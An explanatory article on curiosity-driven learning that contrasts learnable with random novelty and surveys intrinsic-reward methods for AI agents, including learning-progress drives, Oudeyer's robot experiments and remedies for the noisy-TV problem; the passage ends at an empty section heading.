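# Preference for learnable over random novelty as a test of curiosity

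## What is the difference between learnable and random novelty?

Learnable novelty becomes easier to predict with experience, while random novelty does not. A board game with unknown rules is learnable because it becomes easier to follow the longer one watches it. The static on an untuned television is random, and although it never repeats itself, watching it for longer doesn't help one predict it. Curiosity is the motive to find things out when no outside reward depends on the answer. If it exists for the sake of learning, a curious learner should keep watching the game and grow bored with the static.

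The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber makes the same point in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, using an example in which an agent (a program that acts, observes the result and learns from it) is surrounded by red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new geometric pattern that the agent can easily learn. Each blue box contains a generator of white noise, an image in which the brightness of every dot is random. One part of the agent, the predictor, predicts what the agent will observe. Another part, the controller, chooses which box to open and receives a reward whenever the predictor improves. The controller therefore earns rewards for opening red boxes but not blue ones, however long the agent looks at the noise. It only has to learn the simple policy of opening the next unopened red box.

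The reward in this example is intrinsic, meaning that the agent computes it from its own experience or predictions rather than from success at an outside task. A person who does a crossword without a prize is working for something similar. Intrinsic reward doesn't have to depend on improvement, though. A designer could instead reward the agent for encountering things it has rarely seen, or for predicting badly. The agent would then get reward from the blue boxes too, and would keep getting it, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem.

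An unopened blue box is as new to the agent as an unopened red one, so counting past encounters cannot help it choose between them. It can use colour instead, because red boxes have led to progress before. Few real environments have such labels. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, treat the unlabelled case as an open problem for AI systems that generate their own training material. Such a system has to tell apart what it cannot learn, what it has already learned, and what it could still learn, before spending much effort on any of them.

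### Novelty and surprise

*Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) distinguishes two terms that researchers often use interchangeably. Novelty is how rarely the learner has encountered something before, whether or not there is anything to learn from it. A fruit that a shopper has never seen is novel even at a stall that advertises exotic fruit, where she would expect to find unfamiliar kinds. Surprise measures how improbable the learner thought an observation was just before making it. Running into a neighbour of ten years at an airport abroad is surprising, although the neighbour is not novel. According to Barto and colleagues, a learner has to consult its memory to judge novelty and needs an expectation to be surprised.

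*Surprise and novelty in the brain* (Modirshanechi, Becker and colleagues, 2023) uses sequences of shapes to distinguish surprise from novelty. Suppose a viewer watches a red square and a red circle alternate. A blue triangle would be both novel and surprising. A red circle out of turn would be surprising even though the viewer has seen many red circles. If the sequence then switches to alternating blue squares and blue triangles, the second blue triangle is still fairly novel but causes little surprise, because the viewer expects it. The brain may also distinguish surprise from novelty. The paper cites a group of neurons in the visual cortex of mice that respond strongly to new images but not to familiar images in the wrong place.

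Both quantities have a simple formula. Let *f*(*y*) be the share of all the learner's observations so far that were *y*. One common measure of the novelty of *y* is then −log *f*(*y*). Surprise replaces that share with the probability the learner gave to *y* in the present context *x*:

surprise = −log₂ *p*(*y* | *x*)

Surprise is measured here in bits. An event to which the learner gave a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, an event at 1/8 carries 3 bits, and a certain event carries none. There are other formal measures of surprise, which *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi et al., 2022) classifies. The logarithmic measure is convenient for language models because their training reduces the same quantity.

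Entropy is the average surprise that a source causes in a learner who knows its true probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. In a desert town where it rains one day in a hundred, whether it will rain today has an entropy of about 0.08 bits. White noise has about as much entropy as a screen can show.

Schmidhuber uses "novel" and "surprising" only for patterns that the observer does not yet know but can learn. White noise is therefore neither in his vocabulary, although it is both by the definitions above.

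### Uncertainty that learning removes

Reducible uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, is the kind that more observation would remove. A shopper in an unfamiliar supermarket does not know where the milk is, but will after one or two visits. The next toss of a fair coin involves irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty, because seeing even ten thousand earlier tosses does not help anyone predict it.

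Learnable and random novelty could both produce the same number of bits of surprise. Barto and colleagues repeat an example about a state lottery, in which a draw of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 is exactly as probable as a draw of 5, 11, 19, 26, 34, 41. The two draws therefore carry the same number of bits, although most people would gasp only at the first.

To see the difference, suppose that two programs print strings of twenty letters, using only K, M, R and T. One program picks every letter at random. The other arranges the four letters in a ring (K, M, R, T and back to K) and, after the first letter, flips a fair coin to decide whether to move one or two places forward for each new letter. So K can be followed by M or R, but never by T or another K.

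A learner that knows nothing about either program starts in the same position with both. Both print all four letters equally often. The random program can print about 1.1 trillion different strings and the rule-following program about 2.1 million, so nearly every string in the first few hundred is new as a whole. With no grounds to expect one letter over another, the learner gives each a probability of 1/4, and every letter carries 2 bits of surprise.

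Then the learner starts to count which letters follow which. Modirshanechi and colleagues give a general formula for predictions from counts, which for four letters can take the form

*p*(*y* | *x*) = (*C*(*y* | *x*) + 1) / (*C*(*x*) + 4)

where *C*(*x*) is the number of times the learner has seen some letter follow *x*, and *C*(*y* | *x*) is the number of those times that the letter was *y*. The added constants produce the starting value of 1/4 and keep any probability from being zero. If the counts come out even, the surprise per letter develops like this:

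| Times the learner has seen a letter follow *x* | Surprise at the next letter, rule (bits) | Surprise at the next letter, random (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.42 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 1.13 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 2.00 |

(Real counts are never quite even, so a learner that reads the random strings will for a while pick up patterns that are not there and do slightly worse than 2 bits on average.)

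The two programs are the same in the top row and differ only in what happens to the learner's predictions afterwards. With the rule-following program, practice removes 1 of the initial 2 bits of uncertainty per letter. The other bit remains because it comes from the coin flip inside the program. Most natural material is likewise partly learnable and partly random. With the random program, practice removes none of the 2 bits.

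The one thing a learner can find out about a random source is that it is random, so a learner that is unsure of this has good reason to watch for a while. Barto and colleagues describe this process in a person watching television snow. Each frame remains very improbable and so carries as many bits as ever, but the viewer's beliefs about the source soon stop changing, and the viewer gets bored.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, extend the split between structure and randomness to data of any kind. They look for the program that gives the shortest total description of the data within a fixed computing budget, counting both the program's length and the bits it leaves unexplained. The program's length is their measure of structure, which they call epiplexity, and the unexplained bits are their measure of randomness. Pictures of animals contain a lot of structure,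 but if someone shuffles the pixels, the randomness is high and almost no structure remains to learn. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has almost no structure or randomness by these measures. Schmidhuber makes a similar comparison between an agent in a dark room and an agent in front of a screen of white noise. The dark room soon becomes perfectly predictable and the noise never becomes predictable, so the agent's predictor has no room left to improve in either place.

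How much uncertainty a learner can reduce depends on the learner as well as the material. A very short program can compute the digits of π, but a learner that tries to guess the next digit from the last few will do no better than chance. Cryptography relies on a stronger version of this. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a good pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a secret key into a long string, contains almost no structure for any observer with realistic computing time and no key. Material that an experimenter generates from a rule is therefore effectively random to a subject that can't learn the rule.

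### What Berlyne's account leaves out

The psychologist D. E. Berlyne did much to make curiosity a subject for experiment. Berlyne (1966), in *Curiosity and Exploration*, noted that researchers had mostly ignored exploratory behaviour until about fifteen years earlier. He argued, in a passage quoted by Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016) in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, that exploration responds above all to a group of properties that includes novelty, surprisingness, incongruity and complexity. He called them collative variables because each depends on comparing one piece of information with another. These properties don't separate learnable from random novelty, since a screen of white noise scores high on novelty, surprisingness and complexity, and so does the first page of a text in an unknown but learnable script. Berlyne also thought that an intermediate level of novelty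 is the most rewarding, but this doesn't separate them either, because one can mix noise with something familiar until the mixture is moderately novel and there is still nothing to learn from it. Later writers have sometimes combined the properties even further. *Breaking down and moving beyond novelty as a trigger of curiosity*, a commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, objects to a theory that groups complexity, unexpectedness and uncertainty under novelty.

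### The test

An experimenter can separate the learnable from the random by offering a learner three kinds of material and letting it choose freely. Familiar material is what the learner already predicts well, such as the alphabet in order. Structured unfamiliar material is new but follows a hidden rule that the learner can learn, like the strings from the ring of letters. Random material is just as new but follows no rule. The experimenter records which material the learner chooses and how long it spends on it.

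A learner's choices depend on its motive. A learner that likes to be right will settle on the alphabet. One that likes whatever it has seldom seen will divide its time about evenly between the ring strings and the random strings, because it keeps seeing new strings of both kinds. One that likes surprise will also begin by dividing its time, but it should drift towards the random strings as the surprise of the ring strings falls from 2 bits to 1. Only a learner that wants something to learn should move towards the ring strings, and it should leave them too once its predictions stop improving.

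The learner's first choice therefore reveals very little, unless some cue, such as the colour of the boxes, has already shown it which source is learnable. The evidence is in how its choices change with experience, so an experiment that records only one choice per subject would miss it.

*Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a robot placed among objects, some of which it could learn to control and some of which it could not, such as a second robot that moved on its own. It did not know in advance which were which. It set itself goals and spent its time on those where it was making the most progress. It played first with its own hand, then with a pair of joysticks, then with a toy crane that the joysticks controlled, and within a few hours it had learned to push a ball with the crane. This sequence illustrates the behaviour the test is meant to detect,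 but because the robot was programmed to follow progress, it is not evidence that a learner without such programming would behave the same way.

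## How does a learning-progress drive work?

A learning-progress drive rewards an agent's controller whenever the agent's predictor improves, as in the example of the red and blue boxes. Improvement is harder to measure than error, and the designs below differ mainly in how they measure it.

### From error to improvement

In an early design by Schmidhuber, the controller received a reward whenever the predictor was wrong, so it learned to bring about situations that the predictor predicted poorly. This works well as long as everything in the environment is learnable. The predictor trains on whatever the controller brings about, its errors shrink, the rewards stop, and the controller turns to something else.

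Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, identified two problems with this design. The controller gets stuck on noise, which is the noisy-TV problem. Some regularities are also much harder to learn than others, and a controller that seeks large errors won't necessarily start with the easy ones. The controller needs an estimate of how much its error would fall with further practice, and the size of the current error doesn't provide one.

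He added a confidence module, a third part that learns how large the predictor's error usually is in a given situation. Every new observation changes this estimate a little, and the change becomes the reward:

reward = expected error before the observation − expected error after it

The controller tries to maximise the sum of these rewards over the future, with distant rewards counting for less. In a noisy part of the environment, the expected error settles at a high level and the reward goes to zero. The reward is negative if the agent's predictions turn out worse than it had assumed.

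In another version in the same paper, a network replaces the confidence module. It learns to predict how training will change the predictor's output in each situation, and the reward is the size of the predicted change. Noise pushes the output sometimes up and sometimes down. Each push may be large, but they cancel out in the long run, so the network gradually learns to expect a change of about zero.

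Schmidhuber tested a system with a confidence module in a very small simulated world of 100 states, where some reactions to the agent's actions were random and others deterministic. Its error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times as fast as that of an agent that explored at random. The comparison did not include the older design, which rewards error, so the result shows that directed exploration helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from rewarding improvement in particular.

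### Compression progress

In later work Schmidhuber measured improvement by compression. A good predictor shortens the record of what an agent has observed, because anyone who has the predictor only needs a list of corrections for the places where it goes wrong. Let *C*(*p*, *h*) be the number of bits it takes to write down the predictor *p* together with the corrections that turn its predictions into the actual history *h*. The reward for a learning step is then

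reward = *C*(old predictor, *h*) − *C*(new predictor, *h*)

Fifty of the twenty-letter strings from the ring of letters K, M, R and T contain 1,000 letters, which take 2,000 bits to record at 2 bits each. A learner that uses the rule needs 2 bits for the first letter of each string and 1 bit for each of the other nineteen, or 1,050 bits in total, plus the bits needed to state the rule. Its reward for discovering the rule is therefore 950 bits minus the number needed to state it. The learner gets this reward only once, because afterwards its old and new predictors are the same.

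Fifty random strings take 2,000 bits to encode, both before and after any amount of study. A predictor could memorise them and stop making mistakes, but it would then have to contain all 2,000 bits, so the total for predictor and strings would not fall.

Under the formula, an agent can make progress without new observations, because finding a pattern in its old records lets it compress them further. Schmidhuber also points out that the reward from revisiting something may rise for a while before it falls, as when a learner begins to make sense of material that at first looked like noise. No method can find the shortest description of every history, so any real learner will miss some regularities and get no reward for encountering them. Computing time is another limit, because testing each new predictor on the agent's whole history takes longer as that history grows. The systems Schmidhuber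 built used only part of the history.

### Surprise, learning progress and information gain

Let *h* be everything a learner has observed so far, *y* its next observation, and *θ* the hidden rule that produces the observations. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, which asks whether a sequence model's predictions could supply a curiosity reward, compare surprise, which is −log₂ *p*(*y* | *h*) in this notation, with two other candidates:

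learning progress = log₂ *p*′(*y* | *h*) − log₂ *p*(*y* | *h*)

information gain = average of log₂ [*p*(*θ* | *h*, *y*) / *p*(*θ* | *h*)]

In the formula for learning progress, *p*′ is the probability the learner would assign to *y* after learning from *y*. Information gain measures how far the observation shifts the learner's beliefs about the rule. The average covers all the rules and observations the learner considers possible, weighted by their probability.

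Surprise and information gain are closely related. By Bayes' rule, the fraction in the last formula equals *p*(*y* | *h*, *θ*) / *p*(*y* | *h*). Its logarithm is the learner's surprise at *y* minus the surprise of someone who already knows the rule. The average surprise of someone who knows the rule is the irreducible entropy, so

expected surprise = information gain + irreducible entropy

Elmoznino and colleagues prove this for an agent whose actions affect what it observes, if its predictions follow Bayes' rule exactly. The equation also explains the noisy-TV problem. An agent that seeks surprise is rewarded for both terms on the right, but only the information gain falls to zero as the agent learns, so the other term keeps rewarding it for watching noise.

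Two coins can illustrate the equation. The learner knows that one is fair. For the other, it considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. It gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss of either coin, so either toss produces 1 bit of surprise.

With the fair coin, someone who knows the rule is just as surprised as the learner, so the information gain is 1 − 1 = 0. With the other coin, someone who knew its probability of heads *θ* would have an average surprise of

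−*θ* log₂ *θ* − (1 − *θ*) log₂ (1 − *θ*)

This is 1 bit if the coin is fair, but only 0.29 bits if it lands on heads 95% of the time. The average over all values of *θ* is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits. The information gain of the first toss is therefore 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

Suppose the coin lands on heads. The learner now gives heads a probability of 2/3 for the next toss, and its expected surprise falls to 0.92 bits. The irreducible part is still 0.72 bits on average, so the second toss has an information gain of 0.20 bits. (Tails would have led to the same figures.) The values for later tosses are averages over the results that the learner might have seen by then:

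| Toss | Expected surprise, unknown coin (bits) | Information gain, unknown coin (bits) | Expected surprise, fair coin (bits) | Information gain, fair coin (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.007 | 1.00 | 0 |

An agent that seeks surprise has no preference on the first toss. If it starts with the unknown coin, it should switch to the fair one on the second toss, because the fair coin still offers a full bit of surprise. An agent that seeks information gain should stay with the unknown coin, but by the hundredth toss it has almost nothing left to learn from that coin either.

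### Splitting experience into regions

Unlike a learner judging a coin's bias, a robot in a room full of toys can't consider every possibility. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) therefore estimates progress from the robot's record of its own errors.

The obvious way to measure learning progress is to compare the robot's average error in the last few moments with its average error shortly before. This can register progress when the robot has learned nothing. *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a robot in front of a television that shows only static. The robot predicts badly with its eyes open and perfectly with its eyes closed. Its error falls whenever it closes its eyes, which counts as progress, so it can get stuck opening and closing them.

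Their algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, measures progress by comparing the robot's prediction errors in similar situations. When the robot's eyes are closed, it compares its error with its error the last time they were closed, and finds no progress. The robot has to work out for itself which situations are similar.

The robot stores each experience as a list of numbers: its sensor readings, the settings of the action it took, and what it sensed next. At first all experiences belong to a single region. Once a region contains more than a certain number of them (250 in one version), the algorithm cuts it in two along one of the numbers, such as the pitch of a sound that the robot made. It chooses the cut that leaves the outcomes within each half as similar as possible. Every region has its own predictor, which looks up the most similar experience in the region and predicts the same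 outcome again. Every region also has its own list of past errors, from which the algorithm calculates

learning progress = mean error in an earlier window − mean error in the latest window

The window slides forward as new errors come in. To choose an action, the robot generates several candidates, finds the region each belongs to, and takes the one whose region has recently shown the most progress. A fixed share of its actions are random, so it sometimes visits regions it would otherwise ignore.

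### The robot experiments

Oudeyer and colleagues first tried the algorithm on a simulated two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy. The robot had to predict how far away the toy would be after each action. It could set the speed of each wheel and the pitch of a sound, and the sound controlled the toy. In one band of pitches the toy moved at random. In another it jumped to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. In the third the toy stood still, and the distance depended on how the robot drove. The robot had no information about these bands, or even about which of its settings was the pitch.

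For about 250 steps the robot tried everything equally often. It then concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump to it. When it could predict those almost perfectly, it switched to the sounds that stopped the toy and began to vary its wheel speeds. It rarely produced the sounds that made the toy move at random.

In *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, Oudeyer and Kaplan describe how the robot learned to tell the random band from the harder learnable band. It first separated the easy sounds from all the others, which left both bands in the same region. While it focused on the easy sounds, its occasional random actions gave it enough experience to split that region too. After the second split, it could detect its progress in the harder band, which the noise had hidden until then.

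In 100 repetitions, the robot learned the harder band about 2.6 times as fast as one that acted at random, and it ended with slightly smaller errors. In a typical run, though, the random robot learned more about the harder band over the first 3,000 actions, because a third of its actions fell there by chance. A robot that always chose the action with the largest expected error wasted much of its time on the unpredictable toy. The 1991 experiment did not include this comparison with a reward for error.

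The playground experiment used a physical robot, Sony's AIBO dog, on a baby's play mat. The robot could turn its head, bite, and bash with a leg. One toy was suitable for biting and another for bashing. The robot could sense whether a toy was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. It was not programmed with the information that biting has no effect unless there is something to bite.

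In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the robot began with random movements and then spent a while just looking around. Next it bit in all directions, usually at nothing, and after that bashed in all directions. It then went back to moving its head, but now kept its gaze near one of the toys and learned how the toy came into view and disappeared. After this it repeatedly bit the toy it could bite, and finally it bashed the other one. The order partly reflects difficulty, since looking around involves two settings, biting three and bashing four.

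A run with the real robot took hours, so the researchers recorded several thousand of its actions, trained a simulation on them, and used it for 200 more runs. Every run included a period of repeated successful biting, and 78% included one of successful bashing. In 34% of runs, the robot started by looking around, and then both biting and bashing went from aimless to aimed. The researchers consider this high given how many orders are possible, but about two thirds of the runs departed from the pattern in some way.

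Oudeyer and Smith (2016), in *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process*, describe similar variety in a version with a second robot that imitated the learner's sounds. Most runs moved from uncoordinated movements to the toys and ended with the learner making sounds at the other robot. Some runs reversed these stages, even with the same initial settings. An observer therefore can't recognise the drive from the order of activities alone, and also has to know how fast the learner was improving at each one.

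### Three marks in behaviour

Oudeyer and Smith imagine a learner with four activities to choose from. It has mastered one, cannot learn another, and can learn the remaining two at different speeds. The formula for learning progress determines which one it chooses.

The learner will neglect the activity it has mastered, because its errors there are low in both windows and the difference is zero. It will also neglect the unlearnable activity, where its errors are high in both windows, but only after trying it. Schmidhuber (2006), in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, likewise writes that babies and scientists lose interest in things "predicted to remain unpredictable despite some effort", so the effort precedes the loss of interest. Of the two learnable activities, the learner will take up the one where its errors fall faster, then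 move on to the other as its progress flattens. It may switch before it has fully mastered the first, if the other now offers faster progress.

How soon the learner moves on depends on what else is available. Suppose it has a bag of coins with unknown biases and always chooses the toss with the highest information gain. It will toss every coin once before tossing any coin again, because the first toss of a coin provides 0.28 bits and the second only 0.20. An observer might mistake this for a preference for novelty, but could tell the two apart by adding coins that the learner knows to be fair. These would be just as new, but tossing them would provide no information about their bias, so the learner should ignore them.

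### Noise and false progress

The coins also show how strongly noise can attract the drive while the learner is finding out that it is noise. Suppose the learner thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have an unknown bias. The first toss then has an information gain of 0.14 bits, even if the coin is fair. The gain shrinks towards zero with more tosses.

The drive can also respond to progress that isn't real. Suppose a coin is fair but the learner starts from a uniform prior. After one toss lands on heads, the learner raises its probability for heads from 1/2 to 2/3. The formula for learning progress counts this as a gain of log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits, because the learner would now better predict the toss it has just seen. But its prediction of the next toss is worse, with an average surprise of 1.08 bits instead of 1. Oudeyer and colleagues raise a related objection to Schmidhuber's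 1991 method, which compares the error in a situation before and after experiencing it once. They argue that this fails for predictors that memorise an experience in one go, and that the result of a single experience depends too much on chance.

Averaging over a window reduces the effect of chance but takes a lot of data. Suppose a learner's errors vary between attempts with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the averages of two successive windows of 25 attempts will then vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(2/25), or about 0.28. If practice reduces the error by 0.002 per attempt, the real difference between the windows is only 0.05, far too small to detect. With windows of 100 attempts, the chance variation falls to 0.14 and the real difference grows to 0.20. But the learner then needs 200 attempts for its first estimate, and it will be slow to detect when its progress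 ends.

The controller makes this harder by choosing the activity with the highest estimate. Some estimates will be high by chance, most often where the errors vary most, so the controller will sometimes choose noise. It will then collect more errors there, and the estimate will fall. If the estimate for a learnable activity is low by chance, the mistake can last longer, because the controller stops choosing that activity and can only correct the estimate if a random action leads back to it.

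## Why do novelty-seeking agents get stuck on noise?

An agent rewarded for novelty or surprise can get stuck on noise because noise keeps producing both. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. Designers add an intrinsic reward, such as one for novelty or surprise, when outside reward is so rare that the agent might never find it by chance. If the environment contains a source of noise, the agent can do worse with the added reward than without it.

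### How the trap closes

An example is an agent in a building where one room contains a television. In every frame, each of the screen's 200 dots is black or white at random. The agent's predictor predicts each dot's color as a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The reward is the prediction error, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors for all the dots.

Before any training, a predictor's best output is 0.5 for every dot. Its error is then 0.5 per dot, whatever the dot's colour, so the reward is √(200 × 0.5²), or about 7.07. Suppose each of the other rooms contains a poster with a fixed pattern of 200 dots. The first look at a poster also brings a reward of about 7.07, so the television has no advantage at the start.

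As the predictor learns the posters, the reward for looking at them falls towards zero. The best prediction for the static is still 0.5, so the reward for watching it stays at 7.07. The controller learns which room gives the most reward and spends more and more time with the television. While it is there, the predictor trains only on static and doesn't improve, so the reward doesn't fall. Learning the posters makes the problem worse, because each poster the agent learns stops being a rewarding alternative to the television.

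A reward for novelty can have the same effect. One common formula is 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of times the agent has encountered the current state, but the result depends on what counts as the same state. If a state is a picture, the television alone has 2²⁰⁰ (about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰) possible states, so almost every frame is new and earns the full reward of 1. If a state is a position in the building, the hundredth visit to either the television or a poster earns 0.1. The agent then won't get stuck, but it has no reason to prefer the posters.

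Novelty-seeking agents can get stuck on things that aren't random. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) explains that prediction error can arise because the predictor has seen too few similar examples, because the outcome is random, because the predictor lacks necessary information or is too simple, or because its training fails to find the best solution. Only the first is a good reason to explore. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a curious warehouse robot that keeps watching another robot because it doesn't understand what the other is trying to do.

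### The maze with a television

For a long time the television was mainly a thought experiment. Burda, Edwards and colleagues built a simulated television for *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They had tested agents that seek prediction error in dozens of video games and other simulations. They hadn't noticed the problem in the games, so they designed an environment to produce it.

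The environment was a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and received an outside reward of 1 for reaching it. Agents with only this reward never found the goal. Agents that also received a reward for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that let the agent switch it to a random channel.

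The television drastically slowed learning, but with enough training some agents still reached the goal consistently. For them, it was a strong distraction rather than a permanent trap. However, they received an outside reward for reaching the goal, which gave them a reason to leave the television. An agent without that reward might have stayed longer.

Ordinary games can contain the same trap. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player explores a series of dangerous rooms. Burda and colleagues used a version that sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting what it would see next ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because near the boundary it could not predict whether one more step would take it across. It scored 400 points on average, while an agent without intrinsic reward scored 2,497.

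Mavor-Parker and colleagues identified another case in *Bank Heist*, where the player drives through mazes and robs banks. The banks move to random places whenever the car enters or leaves a maze. A curious agent kept driving in and out, dropping dynamite as it went, because it could not predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode.

### Ignoring what the agent cannot affect

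One remedy is to remove the noise from the agent's view before calculating the reward. Deepak Pathak and others introduced a method of this kind in 2017, and Burda and colleagues tested it on a large scale. A network learns to work out which action the agent took between two successive observations, and in the process it learns to summarise each observation in a short list of numbers, called features. The agent then receives a reward for errors in predicting the features rather than the picture itself.

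The features can leave out a television that plays by itself, because it shows nothing about what the agent did. The method fails when the agent has a remote control, because pressing the button changes the screen. The screen then helps identify the agent's action, even though what appears on it is still random. One of the two kinds of agent that slowed down in the maze with the television used these features, and so did the agent in *Bank Heist*.

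Burda and colleagues point out that the features may also omit important parts of the environment that the agent cannot immediately affect. An agent using these features would ignore static, but it might also ignore a board game that other people were playing, even if it could learn a lot by watching.

### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues proposed replacing the prediction problem with one whose answers are deterministic. A neural network with random, fixed weights converts each observation into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, learns to produce the same list from the same observation, and its error is the reward. The numbers are meaningless, but they give every observation exactly one correct answer, which the predictor will produce only if it has trained on something similar.

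To check this, the researchers trained a predictor on pictures of handwritten digits, mostly zeros plus a varying number of examples of one other digit. The more examples of that digit the predictor trained on, the smaller its error on new ones. The error therefore roughly tracks how often the agent has seen similar things, which makes it a measure of novelty.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the method scored 8,152 points on average, above the human average of 4,753. Once the agent had collected all the points it had learned to get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or passing between laser gates. The researchers suggest it may do this because such dangerous states are hard to reach and so remain rare in its experience.

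Random network distillation gives each image a fixed answer for the agent to predict, but a noisy television can keep supplying new images. In a simple grid of rooms, Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents an action that filled about half of their view with random values. Agents using random network distillation explored well without this action and poorly with it. They also modified *Space Invaders* and a *Mario* game so that one action replaced the game picture with a random photograph. This action trapped both agents using random network distillation and agents using the features from 2017.

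It also trapped agents that train several predictors on the same data and get a reward when the predictors disagree. In theory this method should avoid noise, because with enough data all the predictors settle on the same average. It worked in the grid of rooms but failed in the video games, and in *Mario* it did worse with random dots than with photographs. The researchers think that both disagreement and random network distillation fail when the trap contains many new states.

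*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) defines an observation as new if the agent would need more than a few steps to reach it from the observations in its memory. In one test, the agent could fire, which changed what it saw. The changed view was only one step away from the previous one, so it didn't count as new. Changing the channel on a television with a remote control doesn't produce anything new by this definition either, so the agent can ignore the television without estimating what is learnable.

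### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues keep the reward for error but deduct the part they attribute to noise. Their network makes two predictions for each part of the next observation, its average value and its variance, which measures how widely it will scatter around that average. The reward is

reward = squared error − *λ* × predicted variance

where *λ* controls the size of the deduction. For a random black or white dot, the best prediction is an average of 0.5 with a variance of 0.25. The squared error is also 0.25, so with *λ* = 1 nothing remains.

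The network could earn an easy excuse by predicting a large variance everywhere. To prevent this, its training minimises

squared error / predicted variance + log(predicted variance)

A larger predicted variance reduces the first term but increases the second. The sum is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error, so predicting a high variance reduces the sum only where the errors are large.

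The researchers tested the idea with pairs of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 was always followed by the same picture, and a picture of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary predictor kept giving a much larger reward for the random pairs. With the deduction, the rewards for the two kinds of pair became equal. In the grid of rooms, noise barely affected how much agents with the deduction explored, and in the modified video games they did much better than the others when noise was available.

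The results depend on how heavily training penalises a large predicted variance. With a light penalty, an agent in the grid of rooms discovered 100 new states without noise and 92 with it. With a penalty ten times as heavy, it discovered 85 without noise and only 5 with it. The researchers also acknowledge that the network may deduct more or less than the irreducible part of the error, and that its variance estimates can be unreliable in unfamiliar surroundings. This is a serious weakness for an explorer, because the network can classify errors on difficult but learnable material as noise for as long as those errors last.

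### Rewarding improvement

None of these remedies measures whether the agent is getting better at predicting. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, return to that idea, which goes back to Schmidhuber's work in 1991, with a method they call Learning Progress Monitoring. The predictor trains at regular intervals. A second network, the error model, learns how large the predictor's error was in each situation before the latest round of training. The reward is

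reward = expected log error before the latest training − log error now

The error model supplies an average, so the reward depends less on luck than it would if the comparison used a single observation. Hou and colleagues prove that the reward is zero when the information gain is zero and, under a further condition, that the information gain is zero when the reward is zero. The proof assumes simple, uniform noise. They also show that comparing the predictor with a single earlier version can produce a negative reward even when the agent has gained information.

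In the test with pairs of digits, the rewards for random and predictable pairs both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The method that deducts predicted variance took about 400 steps, and until then it rewarded the two kinds of pair differently, so an agent would have favoured the random ones for a while.

Hou and colleagues also compared the methods on a standard problem in which a car moves through a valley. They divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent could choose to freeze the car and see random numbers instead of its true position and speed.

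| What the agent receives reward for | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement (Learning Progress Monitoring) | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement between predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Distance in time from earlier observations | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus predicted variance | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
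| Error in features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Noise reduced exploration least for Learning Progress Monitoring, which rewards improvement, and most for the features from 2017, as one would expect when an action triggers the noise. But three of the other methods explored more than Learning Progress Monitoring when there was no noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because each method had only five runs and the standard deviation between Learning Progress Monitoring's runs was 14.6 percentage points, more than twice the lead.

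Results were similar in a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 positions. Agents rewarded for improvement visited an average of 1,434 positions when one wall showed random dots, and 1,340 when an action replaced the view with a random photograph. Both were the best results for that type of noise. Without noise, a method that rewards distance in time from earlier observations did best, with 1,276.

### A grid that is half learnable and half noise

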